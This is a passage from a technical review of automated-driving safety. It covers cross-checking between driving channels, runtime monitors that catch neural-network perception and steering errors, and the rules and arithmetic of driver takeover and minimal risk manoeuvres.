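1. Cross-channel analysis compares every plan with every world model, which is a channel's internal description of the scene, including the objects around the car and their predicted paths. Three channels give nine combinations, and the analysis estimates the risk in each one over the next few seconds.
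2. Safety fusion combines these risks with the results of conventional fault monitors and a check that the car is within its ODD. It produces one safety score per channel, which can be as simple as zero or one.
3. The arbiter chooses a channel with a good score, also taking comfort and efficiency into account.

In one illustration, a child is crossing the street and only one of three channels plans to stop. A majority vote on the plans would keep the car moving. Cross-checking can reveal the danger, because the plans to continue lead to a collision in any world model that places the child in the car's path. The analysis can also account for traffic rules. A channel that stops for a red light can report the light as its reason, which lowers the score of a channel that plans to accelerate.

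Choosing between alternatives by checking their output is an old idea in conventional software. With recovery blocks, a program tests its own result and, if the test fails, returns to a saved state and tries a different method. Ashmore and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which recovery blocks handled 165 of 222 potential failures (74%) in a naval command system written by professional programmers. A car cannot return to a saved state, so its arbiter has to reject a bad plan before the car carries it out.

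Daruma has no comparable figure because Fu and colleagues left the detailed algorithms and the evaluation to later work. They also warn that adding a poor channel can make the whole system worse.

### The Safety Shell: switching before the last safe moment

The Safety Shell, by Hanselaar and colleagues, implements the same idea with a complete switching algorithm. The two projects share several researchers, so they don't provide independent support for cross-checking. Every tenth of a second, the Safety Shell checks every plan against every world model. It multiplies the estimated probability of each possible event, such as a collision, by its severity and adds up the results. If the total for a plan exceeds a threshold in any world model, the arbiter calculates the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car can continue with the plan and still avoid the danger by braking hard.

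In the simulations, the arbiter followed these rules:

1. A plan counts as safe if no danger lies ahead or the last safe moment is at least 1.9 seconds away. Among channels with safe plans, the arbiter prefers the one that its designers ranked highest.
2. If the current plan is no longer safe, another channel with a safe plan can take over. The second-ranked channel becomes eligible when 1.5 seconds remain, and the third when 1 second remains.
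3. If no channel offers a safe plan and at most 0.4 seconds remain, the car brakes hard.

The waiting times give the current channel a chance to correct itself and prevent the car from reacting to a brief false alarm. But a channel that takes over late has to brake harder. Hanselaar and colleagues estimate a suitable time from the speed *v*, the car's maximum braking *b*<sub>max</sub> and the gentler braking *b* that the new channel should not exceed:

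*t* = (*v*/2) × (1/*b* − 1/*b*<sub>max</sub>).

At 20 m/s, with *b*<sub>max</sub> = 8 m/s² and *b* = 3.5 m/s², the result is about 1.6 seconds. If the new channel may brake at 4.5 m/s², 1 second is enough.

In one simulation, a pedestrian was about to step onto the road. Channel 1 placed the pedestrian too far from the kerb and planned to drive on, while channel 2 had the correct position. The arbiter stayed with channel 1 when 1.6 seconds remained before the last safe moment, then switched to channel 2 when 1.5 seconds remained. The car continued its trip without emergency braking.

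### What the Safety Shell simulations measured

Hanselaar and colleagues compared six designs in Matlab. The baselines were a single channel, a monitor with emergency braking, a design that plans only in space that both channels show as free, and an RSS design with three world models but only one planner. The other two were two-channel and three-channel versions of the Safety Shell. The researchers manually inserted errors such as missed objects, wrong predictions and dangerous plans, and in most tests they ran each scenario at 18 speeds from 29 to 90 km/h.

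The table shows the results for two scenarios, one in which the car fails to detect a pedestrian in its lane and one in which it fails to detect an oncoming vehicle at a junction. "Arrived" means the car reached its goal in reasonable time.

| Design | Collided, error in channel 1 | Arrived, error in channel 1 | Collided, same error in channels 1 and 2 | Arrived, same error in channels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
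| Single channel | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor with emergency braking | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Shared free space | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RSS with three world models | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The collision figures follow almost directly from the inserted errors, because a design hit the object exactly when it lacked a correct world model. If channel 2 shared 30% of channel 1's misses, the two-channel designs would collide in about 30% of these cases. The simulations cannot show whether the real share is 3% or 80%. The three-channel designs never collided because the third channel always detected the object, and the researchers did not test an error in all three channels at once.

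The RSS design scored 50% because it arrived at every speed in one scenario and at none in the other, where it had no second planner to find a way around the pedestrian. The percentages are therefore not probabilities of success in traffic.

The simulations are more informative about how a design responds once one channel has detected the danger. When the first two channels both planned a dangerous path but had correct world models, every design with more than one channel avoided a collision. In another test, channel 1 missed a pedestrian and channel 2 missed a vehicle in the next lane. All designs except the single channel stayed safe, though the two-channel Safety Shell had to brake hard before letting the vehicle pass and overtaking the pedestrian.

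The designs differed more when channel 2 reported a phantom, in this case a nonexistent pedestrian in the lane. Both the monitor and the RSS design braked at 8 m/s² and failed to reach the goal, while the Safety Shell braked at only 0.2 m/s² on average and always reached it. A channel with a full planner can search for a path around a phantom, so the arbiter does not have to determine whether the object is real. This advantage would be smaller on a narrow street with no room to pass.

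Some of the advantage also comes from how Hanselaar and colleagues defined the baselines. The monitor design scored 0% for arrival because its rules end automated driving after any intervention. They acknowledge that it could be extended to resume the trip, as the Safety Shell does. They also set the risk threshold by the experimenter's judgment of what was too dangerous. In addition, they gave every world model accurate predictions except where they had inserted an error, whereas real channels would produce many small disagreements at once.

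A more detailed simulator would produce some of these disagreements, but only those that follow from its models of sensors and traffic. For example, if its rain dims the camera image without scattering the lidar's pulses, the two sensors will appear to fail together less often than they do in real rain. Hanselaar and colleagues say it would be a fallacy to generalise their results to all driving, and they plan more realistic simulations. One of their concerns is that, on a crowded street, each channel's world model could make the other channels' plans look dangerous. The arbiter might then find no plan safe enough, and the car would not move.

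## Experiments on on-board safety monitors

Running a second complete driving system is expensive, so researchers also try to catch AI errors with a monitor, a smaller program that runs beside a single network. The monitor computes a signal from the network's input, internal values or output and raises an alarm when the signal crosses a threshold. In many experiments, the monitor processes recorded images, so its alarms have no effect on the drive. In tests with the vehicle in the loop, an alarm brakes a real or simulated car, so these tests also show whether the alarm came early enough.

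Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by the problem they detect:

- ODD monitors check whether the vehicle is within its ODD, usually with fixed rules and additional sensors.
- Out-of-distribution monitors check whether the input resembles the training data.
- Out-of-model-scope monitors look for signs that the network's output is wrong, for example in its internal values or its confidence.

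They applied all three monitors to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and angle with a permitted approach path. Adding fog to the images doesn't change the position or angle, so only the other two monitors can react to it.

Dario and colleagues evaluate monitors with measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). For single images, safety gain is the monitor's coverage, meaning the share of dangerous errors it rejects, and availability cost is its false-alarm rate. As originally defined, safety gain applies to the whole system and can be negative, since a monitor can make a system less safe.

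### Detecting unfamiliar input

The runway experiment uses a simple detector of unfamiliar input that measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, edge content and entropy (the variety of pixel values). Engineers fit a statistical distribution to each measure on the training images and set limits that exclude, for example, the most extreme 1%. An image outside any limit triggers an alarm. If each limit excludes a different 1% of normal images, the four together reject 4% of them, which at ten frames a second means a false alarm every 2.5 seconds on average.

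More complex detectors use the network's internal values. One, Outside-the-Box, records the range of these values during training and flags any image whose values fall outside that range.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should judge monitors by how well they detect wrong output, not unfamiliar input. A network often classifies images unlike its training data correctly, and an alarm on such an image discards a correct output. The network also makes mistakes on images that closely resemble its training data, and a detector of unfamiliar input misses these mistakes. Nobody can say exactly where unfamiliar input begins, either. For example, one network's accuracy fell from 94% on ordinary photographs to 80% when the researchers doubled their brightness and 38% when they quadrupled it, with no particular brightness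 at which the photographs became unfamiliar.

With these accuracies, even a perfect detector might achieve little. Suppose half the photographs in a test are ordinary and half are brightened by a factor of two, and the detector rejects exactly the brightened ones. It would catch only 76% of the network's errors, and 80% of its alarms would be for correct outputs.

Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, using two network designs. Some sets contained new types of object, others blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and the rest images manipulated to fool the network. Every output for a new type of object is wrong by definition, but the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in most experiments on these sets, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. It missed a larger share in the other sets.

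The team also compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box detected the largest share of wrong outputs but not the largest share of unfamiliar images, so a developer who relied on the usual test could choose the wrong monitor. Fitting Outside-the-Box only to training images that the network had classified correctly raised the average share of errors it detected from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms. These experiments used small photographs of single objects, not street scenes. For monitors that need a threshold, the researchers also picked the best value using the correct answers, which a developer cannot do in advance.

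A monitor can also learn to predict errors directly. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes one that learns from degraded data to estimate how risky the network's output is for a given input. Since the monitor takes the same input as the network, a dirty lens can cause errors in both.

### Predicting when a steering network will fail

A wrong output is hard to define for a network that steers directly, because several steering angles may be acceptable at any moment. Misbehaviour predictors are instead designed to raise an alarm a few seconds before the car leaves the road or hits something.

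*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) introduced a misbehaviour predictor called SelfOracle. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After training on normal driving, the autoencoder reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones poorly. SelfOracle measures the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels, and averages this error over several recent frames so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

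To set the threshold, Stocco and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the reconstruction errors from normal driving. They choose the value that only a given share of normal frames should exceed. In one of their examples, the average error is 0.038, and accepting false alarms in 1% of normal frames gives a threshold of about 0.065. The method requires no examples of failures, but it sets only the expected false-alarm rate, so developers still have to measure the coverage.

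The researchers tested SelfOracle on recorded drives from the Udacity simulator. Three steering networks trained in sunshine drove on three tracks, with darkness, rain, snow and fog added. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in a three-second window that ended at least four seconds before the failure. Overall, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. The results for one of the networks, Nvidia's DAVE-2, depended heavily on the alarm threshold.

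| Accepted false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in bad weather or darkness | Alarms in bad weather or darkness that preceded a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 4.2% | 13.4% | 33% |
| 1% | 55% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 37% |

*False-alarm rates are shares of three-second windows without an approaching failure.*

The stricter threshold reduces false alarms in normal driving from about one every 70 seconds to one every 17 minutes, but the monitor then misses almost half of the failures. In bad weather or darkness, about two out of three alarms are false at either threshold, because the network often copes with unfamiliar conditions, as Guérin and colleagues argue.

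Reconstruction error depends only on the image, so it cannot directly reveal a defect in the steering network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested two signals that come from steering networks themselves. The first is the variance of the steering angles from a deep ensemble, which consists of several copies of the network trained from different random starting values. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one network. It runs the network repeatedly on the same image, switching off a random share of the neurons each time, and measures the variance of the results.

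Grewal and colleagues set the thresholds with a gamma distribution, as for SelfOracle. They used recorded simulator drives with 265 failures, some in bad weather or darkness and others in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks. They also tested ThirdEye, which monitors a map of the image regions that influence the steering.

| Monitor | Predicted 1 s ahead | Predicted 2 s ahead | Predicted 3 s ahead | Correct alarms, average | Computing time per image |
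|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% | Over 100 times that of an ensemble |

Increasing the ensemble from five to 50 copies hardly changes its coverage but removes most of the false alarms. Every monitor misses at least 16% of failures when predicting them three seconds ahead. The simulated car drives at 30 mph, so it covers about 40 m in that time.

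SelfOracle predicted only 57% of the failures of faulty networks, which occurred in familiar sunny conditions, while the ensembles predicted more than 90%. This advantage may be smaller in a real car. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensembles and ran them on existing recordings, so sound networks processed images from a car steered by a faulty one. In a real car, all the networks in an ensemble would come from the same training process and might share a defect. If they all make the same mistake, the variance in their outputs stays low and the monitor raises no alarm. The false-alarm results are also based on little driving, since the evaluation included only one normal run for each of its three groups of failures.

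DAVE-2 is a small network that outputs a steering angle. Newer end-to-end models output a whole trajectory, and some build on vision-language models, which process text as well as images. Ensembles of such models need far more memory and computing power. A copy of DAVE-2 takes up 4.7 MB, but a model with two billion parameters at two bytes each needs 4 GB, so five copies would need 20 GB. High variance among the copies may also be harmless, because they may choose different plans that are all safe.

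A vision-language model can also describe the scene or explain its plan in words, and a monitor could compare this text with the trajectory. But if the model fails to detect a cyclist, its explanation and trajectory may be consistent and both wrong. A monitor with its own sensor avoids this problem and does not need access to the model's internal values.

### Why most alarms are false

These experiments contain far more failures than normal traffic does, so the share of correct alarms would be much lower on the road. Suppose a dangerous error occurs in 1 of 10,000 situations. A monitor has 95% coverage and raises a false alarm in 1% of situations without such an error. In a million situations:

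- 100 contain a dangerous error, and the monitor detects 95 of them.
- 999,900 contain no dangerous error, and the monitor raises 9,999 false alarms.
- Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are genuine, which is fewer than 1 in 100.

With the symbols from the remaining-risk formula, where *e* is the probability of a dangerous error, *c* the coverage and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine alarms is

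*ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*a*).

Raising coverage to 100% would increase the share of genuine alarms only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 10,500, roughly as low as the error rate. Whether a lower share is acceptable depends on how the vehicle reacts to an alarm. A hundred brief, gentle slowdowns for each genuine alarm might be tolerable, but a hundred emergency stops on a motorway would not be.

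Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring an alarm to persist for several frames. The table shows the effect of requiring three consecutive frames, assuming the monitor detects an error in each frame with 95% probability, independently of the other frames.

| Rule | Coverage | False-alarm rate | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 95% | 1% | 1 in 106 |
| Three frames, false alarms independent | 86% | 0.0001% | 99 in 100 |
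| Three frames, 50% of false alarms continue into the next frame | 86% | 0.25% | 1 in 30 |
| Three frames, 90% of false alarms continue into the next frame | 86% | 0.81% | 1 in 95 |

The rule works very well against false alarms from random image noise, which changes from frame to frame, but does little against those from low sun or an unusual lorry, which stay in view. Coverage may also fall less than the table suggests. For example, if the monitor misses the same 5% of errors in every frame and detects the others in every frame, coverage remains at 95%.

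At ten frames a second, waiting for the third frame also takes 0.2 seconds from the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 m in that time. On wet asphalt, if a pedestrian is 25 m away when the error begins, this wait uses up half of the 0.4 seconds available for detection and switching. Developers therefore need to base the number of frames on the shortest distance at which the monitor still has to help.

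### Plausibility checks and formal rules

A plausibility check detects outputs that cannot be right, even when the correct output is unknown. Its threshold can come from physical limits instead of a statistical fit. If a pedestrian's reported position moves 2 m sideways in a tenth of a second, the implied speed is 20 m/s, so at least one of the positions is wrong. Dario and colleagues also mention checks over time, such as for objects that suddenly appear, and checks on single frames, such as for boxes with unusual proportions.

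Checks between sensors work in a similar way. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows a 1.7 m tall adult at a distance of 40 m as a figure about 43 pixels high. If the radar places the same object at 20 m, a figure of that size would be 0.85 m tall. Either one of the measurements is wrong or the pedestrian is a small child. Because the check has to allow for children, it will also accept some incorrect measurements.

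*Quantification of Plausibility Cross-checks in Safety Related Control System Architecture Design* (Williams, 2019) presents a method for calculating, early in the design process, how well such cross-checks detect electrical and electronic faults in cars. The calculation uses failure rates of hardware components. A neural network has no comparable failure rate for overlooking cyclists, because how often it does so depends on the scenes it encounters. Developers therefore have to use tests to measure what share of AI errors a check detects.

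A formal rule states exactly how signals may change over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present FAME, a framework that converts such rules into small monitoring programs. Engineers write the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measured values with time limits. One example is

G((distance < 30 m ∧ pedestrian) → F<sub>[0, 0.1 s]</sub>(confidence > 0.8)).

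G means "always", and F means "at some point within the stated time". The detector's confidence must therefore exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 m away. Engineers derive the limits from a hazard analysis and adjust them after simulating conditions such as fog or sensor dropouts.

Yang and Wang tested FAME in the CARLA simulator with a forward-facing camera and the detector YOLOv4. Their rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 m ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor flagged 29 of these violations (94%).

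With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the coverage is about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate in ordinary runs could be as high as 3.6%, or one in every 28 runs.

The 94% also refers to violations of the rule, not to dangerous errors. In one flagged run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, but it kept detecting the person. In a more serious case, glare made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking nearby had vanished.

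In both cases the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose an additional rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. The simulator can check this rule because it contains the true class of every object, but a car would need another sensor or channel to supply that information. The same is true of a pedestrian the detector never reports.

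The experiment did not test whether the car could react in time. At 50 km/h on wet asphalt, the 30 m limit leaves only 0.8 seconds for detection and switching, and above about 62 km/h the car cannot stop within 30 m even if it brakes immediately. A rule for faster roads would have to cover a longer distance, where pedestrians appear smaller in the image and a confidence limit of 0.8 might produce more false alarms.

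### How a better network can make a monitor less useful

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) let the monitor brake a simulated car. An end-to-end network drove the car through a city in CARLA, while the monitor used lidar and conventional software to measure the distance and relative speed of objects ahead. The monitor triggered emergency braking based on the braking distance, so its threshold did not depend on training data.

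The researchers saved the network at five stages of training but never changed the monitor. Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, each until the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed each drive exactly, letting the monitor brake only during the last two seconds before a crash, to count the crashes it prevented. Alarms at any other time counted as false and had no effect on the car.

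The table compares versions 2 and 5, the two safest.

| Traffic | Crashes without monitor, version 2 | Crashes without monitor, version 5 | Coverage, version 2 | Coverage, version 5 | Crashes with monitor, version 2 | Crashes with monitor, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 29 | 76% | 57% | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 48 | 32 | 73% | 54% | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 69 | 51 | 75% | 60% | 17.3 | 20.4 |
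| Twice as many of both | 74 | 55 | 74% | 60% | 19.2 | 22.0 |

*Crashes are per 100 km.*

Version 5 is safer than version 2 in all four traffic conditions without the monitor, but it crashes more often in all four when both versions use the monitor. In normal traffic, the monitor prevents 38 of version 2's 50 crashes per 100 km but only about 16 of version 5's 29. Training mainly removed the kind of crashes that the monitor could already prevent, while the number it could not prevent stayed almost the same.

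The car becomes safer only if the network's crash rate falls by a larger factor than the monitor's miss rate (the share of crashes it fails to prevent) rises. In normal traffic, the crash rate fell by a factor of 1.7, but the miss rate rose from 24% to 43%, a factor of 1.8. Averaged over all traffic conditions, version 5 with the monitor had 17 crashes per 100 km, whereas a developer who assumed an unchanged miss rate would have predicted about 11.

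The monitor produced many false alarms, although these could not cause crashes in this experiment. Its false-alarm rate was between 0.4% and 1%. If that rate counts individual simulation steps, ten steps a second would mean a false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds on average. Some of these alarms may have been early warnings of a real crash, but braking for each one would be dangerous on a road with traffic behind the car.

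Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Even the best version of their network crashed about once every 2 to 3 km, and they trained only one series of versions. The effect was also absent between versions 1 and 2, when the crash rate in normal traffic fell by almost half while coverage remained at 76%. Developers cannot know in advance which kind of improvement retraining will bring, so Terrosi and colleagues conclude that they need to test the network and the monitor together after every change to the network, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

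## Experiments on fallback: driver takeover and automatic stopping

When the monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation raised an alarm, the car could only brake hard. A real car may also be able to continue at reduced speed or with fewer functions, pull over, or ask a driver to take over. The best choice depends on the traffic, the time left and which parts of the car still work.

### What each option needs

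| | Driver takeover | Reduced operation | Pulling over | Stopping in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The road, until the driver has control, and the driver | All directions the route requires | Ahead, beside and behind | Ahead, and the course of the lane |
| Computing | The whole driving task until the handover | The whole driving task until the trip ends | A lane change and a stop | A braking path, which the car can plan in advance |
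| Steering | Automatic, then manual | Automatic throughout | Automatic, across at least one lane | Enough to stay in the lane |
| Braking | Automatic, then manual | Automatic throughout | Automatic until standstill | Automatic until standstill |
| Power | Until the handover, then for manual driving | For the rest of the trip | Until standstill, then for the hazard lights | Until standstill, then for the hazard lights |

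After requesting a driver takeover, the car has to keep driving until the driver responds, so this option is more demanding than it looks. If the alarm concerned the perception system, the car may have to rely on that same system in the meantime. A takeover also doesn't help much if the brakes have failed.

Reduced operation usually means driving more slowly, because a slower car can stop within a shorter detection distance. A car that detects obstacles at 80 m, responds after half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can drive at up to 93 km/h and still stop in time. If a sensor failure halves the detection distance to 40 m, the limit falls to about 64 km/h. That speed may be fine in a city, but on a motorway it creates a hazard for the traffic behind.

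In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) modelled how the choice between continuing and stopping affects the hardware a Level 4 car needs. Their model car has eight sensors, two computers, two networks, two power supplies and four steering and braking actuators. After a sensor, computer, network or power failure, the car has to continue with reduced ability. After a steering or braking failure, or if the network becomes too slow, it only has to stop. Continuing requires 70% of the original perception performance, and stopping requires 50%.

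The model car did not meet all the requirements, and fell furthest short in measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after all its radars had failed. It met them all once Ferreira and Fallahi let it stop after losing all its cameras, all its lidars or all its radars. They invented the performance figures, so the result is not evidence of how many sensors a real car needs. It does show that a developer can compensate for missing redundancy by having the car stop more often. The model's cost calculation leaves out the cost of those stops, such as towing and vehicles out of service.

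### The rules for asking a driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets detailed requirements for driver takeover in automated lane keeping systems. It covers their use on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

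The car has to request a takeover as soon as it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation, or an unplanned event such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. The request then proceeds as follows:

1. The car shows a visual warning together with a sound or vibration, and switches off any entertainment on its built-in displays.
2. After four seconds at the latest, it escalates the warning and adds vibration if it had used only sound.
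3. It continues to drive. It may slow down but generally may not stop unless the situation requires it.
4. If the driver has not responded, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began.

After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. A single sensor failure does not count as severe unless something else also affects safe operation, so the car normally has to keep driving for the ten seconds using its remaining sensors.

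The car must also check that a driver is available. It must request a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Detecting a sleeping driver can take much longer. The car needs at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, but each may be up to 30 seconds old. Without them, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before requesting a takeover. With the ten-second wait, a car at 130 km/h could travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 km, after the driver's last sign of availability before it begins to stop. A manufacturer can choose shorter times, but the rules depend on the automated system being able to drive safely by itself for about a minute.

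During a takeover request, the car can hand over control once the driver holds the steering wheel and appears attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver can do both without noticing a motorcycle in the next lane. After the handover, the car must not switch automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls the speed. Steering support may fade out gradually, and emergency braking remains active.

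### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

In a takeover experiment, researchers give participants another activity, issue a request to take over at a chosen moment and measure how long they take to respond. They also need to measure how well participants drive afterwards, such as how far the car drifts in its lane, how hard it brakes and how close it comes to other vehicles. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds without understanding the situation may drive worse than one who takes five.

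An average response time reveals little about how often drivers miss a ten-second deadline. Suppose a developer compares two warnings and finds that the response times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses. All figures here are invented:

| | Warning A | Warning B |
|---|---|---|
| Median response time | 4.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Mean response time | 4.5 s | 5.2 s |
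| Standard deviation of the logarithm | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Responses slower than 10 s | 3.3% | 0.3% |

Drivers respond faster on average to warning A than to warning B, but they miss the deadline 12 times as often with A. Per 10,000 takeover requests, A leads to about 330 automatic stops and B to about 28. Without an automatic stop, each late response would leave the car with no one able to drive it.

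Measuring the slowest responses requires many participants. If 40 participants all respond within ten seconds, up to about 7% of drivers could still be slower, according to the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of drivers are slower, about 300 participants would all have to respond in time. Testing 40 people eight times each would provide weaker evidence, because a slow person is likely to be slow repeatedly and everyone learns to expect the request. Even the first request may surprise a participant less than a commuter who has used the system for months without incident.

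In a simulator, researchers can stage a dangerous situation at the moment of handover without putting anyone at risk, but participants know they cannot be hurt. On a test track, participants feel the car's real motion, but researchers have to keep other vehicles at a safe distance. Neither setting reproduces both the danger and the boredom of a long motorway trip.

### From the warning to standstill

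The table shows how far a car travels if the driver never responds and the car starts to brake at the earliest permitted time. It brakes at 4 m/s², the most that United Nations rules normally allow during a minimal risk manoeuvre. In the last column, the car slows from 130 to 80 km/h at 2 m/s² while it waits for the driver.

| Phase | 60 km/h | 130 km/h | 130 km/h, slowing to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
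| First 4 seconds of warning | 67 m | 144 m | 128 m |
| Another 6 seconds of waiting | 100 m | 217 m | 142 m |
| Braking to standstill | 35 m | 163 m | 62 m |
| Total | 201 m | 524 m | 332 m |

*Distances are rounded separately.*

At 130 km/h, the vehicle covers more than two-thirds of the distance during the warning and waiting time. Slowing down during this time shortens the total distance by more than a third and gives a driver who responds more time before reaching the problem.

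If automated driving has to end at a foreseeable point, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to issue the takeover request early enough to stop before that point. At a constant 130 km/h, it has to do so at least 524 m ahead. The car rarely has that much notice of an unexpected obstacle. At the same speed, it would reach a fallen load 200 m ahead in 5.5 seconds, so it has to respond before the ten-second wait is over.

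For such cases, the regulation provides a separate emergency manoeuvre. If a collision is imminent and braking below 5 m/s² would not prevent it, the car may brake as hard as it can or swerve. A false alarm has very different consequences under the two manoeuvres. The system continues to operate after an emergency manoeuvre and the car can drive off again, but a minimal risk manoeuvre switches the system off and leaves the car where it is until a person moves it. The driver can then reactivate the system only after restarting the car.

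### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

According to Ferreira and Fallahi, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that the timing of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the way the car stops affect safety after a fault. The regulation requires the car to choose the stopping place with the lowest achievable risk. If it cannot change lanes safely, it stops in its own lane. It must switch on the hazard lights when the manoeuvre begins, but it uses the indicators instead while changing lanes.

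The first danger in the lane is the car directly behind. Suppose it follows one second behind at 130 km/h and its driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking at 4.5 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind would have to brake at more than 10 m/s², which few cars can do even on dry asphalt. Gentle braking therefore protects the traffic behind, provided there is no obstacle ahead.

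Once the car is stationary, every approaching vehicle has to avoid it. Let *n* be the number of vehicles that approach before help arrives, *q*<sub>L</sub> the chance that each of them hits the car in its lane, *q*<sub>S</sub> the corresponding chance on the hard shoulder, and *m* the additional chance of a collision while pulling over. Pulling over is safer if

*m* < *n*(*q*<sub>L</sub> − *q*<sub>S</sub>).

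Suppose the car stops for ten minutes in a lane used by 1,000 vehicles an hour, so about 167 vehicles approach it. Assume each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the car in the lane and a 1 in a million chance of hitting it on the shoulder. With these invented figures, pulling over lowers the overall collision risk if the manoeuvre itself causes a collision less than about once in 670 attempts. A car with working sensors should easily achieve this, but one that can no longer see behind it might not. The longer the car would have to wait in the lane, the more risk is acceptable in leaving it. Pulling over can also be the wrong reaction if the car misinterprets what has happened, and an automated car in service has injured a person this way.

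Slowing down first makes the lane change harder, because vehicles in the next lane approach faster. Under United Nations rules, the car should not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 m/s² during a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the car moves towards a slower lane and has indicated for long enough, the clear distance it needs behind it is

*d* = (*v*<sub>a</sub> − *v*)²/(2 × 3.7 m/s²) + *v* × 0.5 s,

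where *v* is the car's speed and *v*<sub>a</sub> the speed of the approaching vehicle. If the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the car has to assume that one is just beyond their range. On a road with a limit of 130 km/h, it has to assume that this vehicle is travelling at 160 km/h.

| Speed at the start of the lane change | Clear distance needed behind |
|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 27 m |
| 80 km/h | 78 m |
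| 40 km/h | 156 m |

A car whose rear sensors reach only 100 m could therefore change lanes at 80 km/h but not at 40 km/h. The requirement is less strict for a lane change onto a hard shoulder, where the car may assume that a vehicle approaching from behind is travelling much more slowly. The rules also require the car to wait three seconds after the manoeuvre starts before it begins to change lanes, unless, for example, the shoulder is about to end or the lane change is as safe as a normal one. A car that brakes from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² during those three seconds slows to 87 km/h, which increases the clear distance it needs from 27 to 68 m.

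Lodder and colleagues simulated a line of three automated cars in which one car's power steering fails and it has to reach the shoulder. The faulty car either starts braking while still in the lane or waits until it has left the lane. If leaving the lane takes three seconds, a car that starts at 33 m/s and immediately brakes at 3.5 m/s² leaves the lane at 22.5 m/s. A car behind it that kept its speed would come 16 m closer in that time. Braking later avoids this, but the faulty car then has to steer onto the shoulder at full speed and travels 99 m further before it stops.

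The simulation was designed to compare the two manoeuvres, so it cannot show how often either would end in a rear-end collision. The other cars use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set time gap, so the simulation includes no distracted drivers. The road is straight, and the planned path does not adapt to approaching traffic, a feature Lodder and colleagues leave for later work. The simulated car also follows almost the same equations of motion that the controller uses to plan, and a real car with damaged steering would deviate from them more.

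### The new UN rules for automated driving systems

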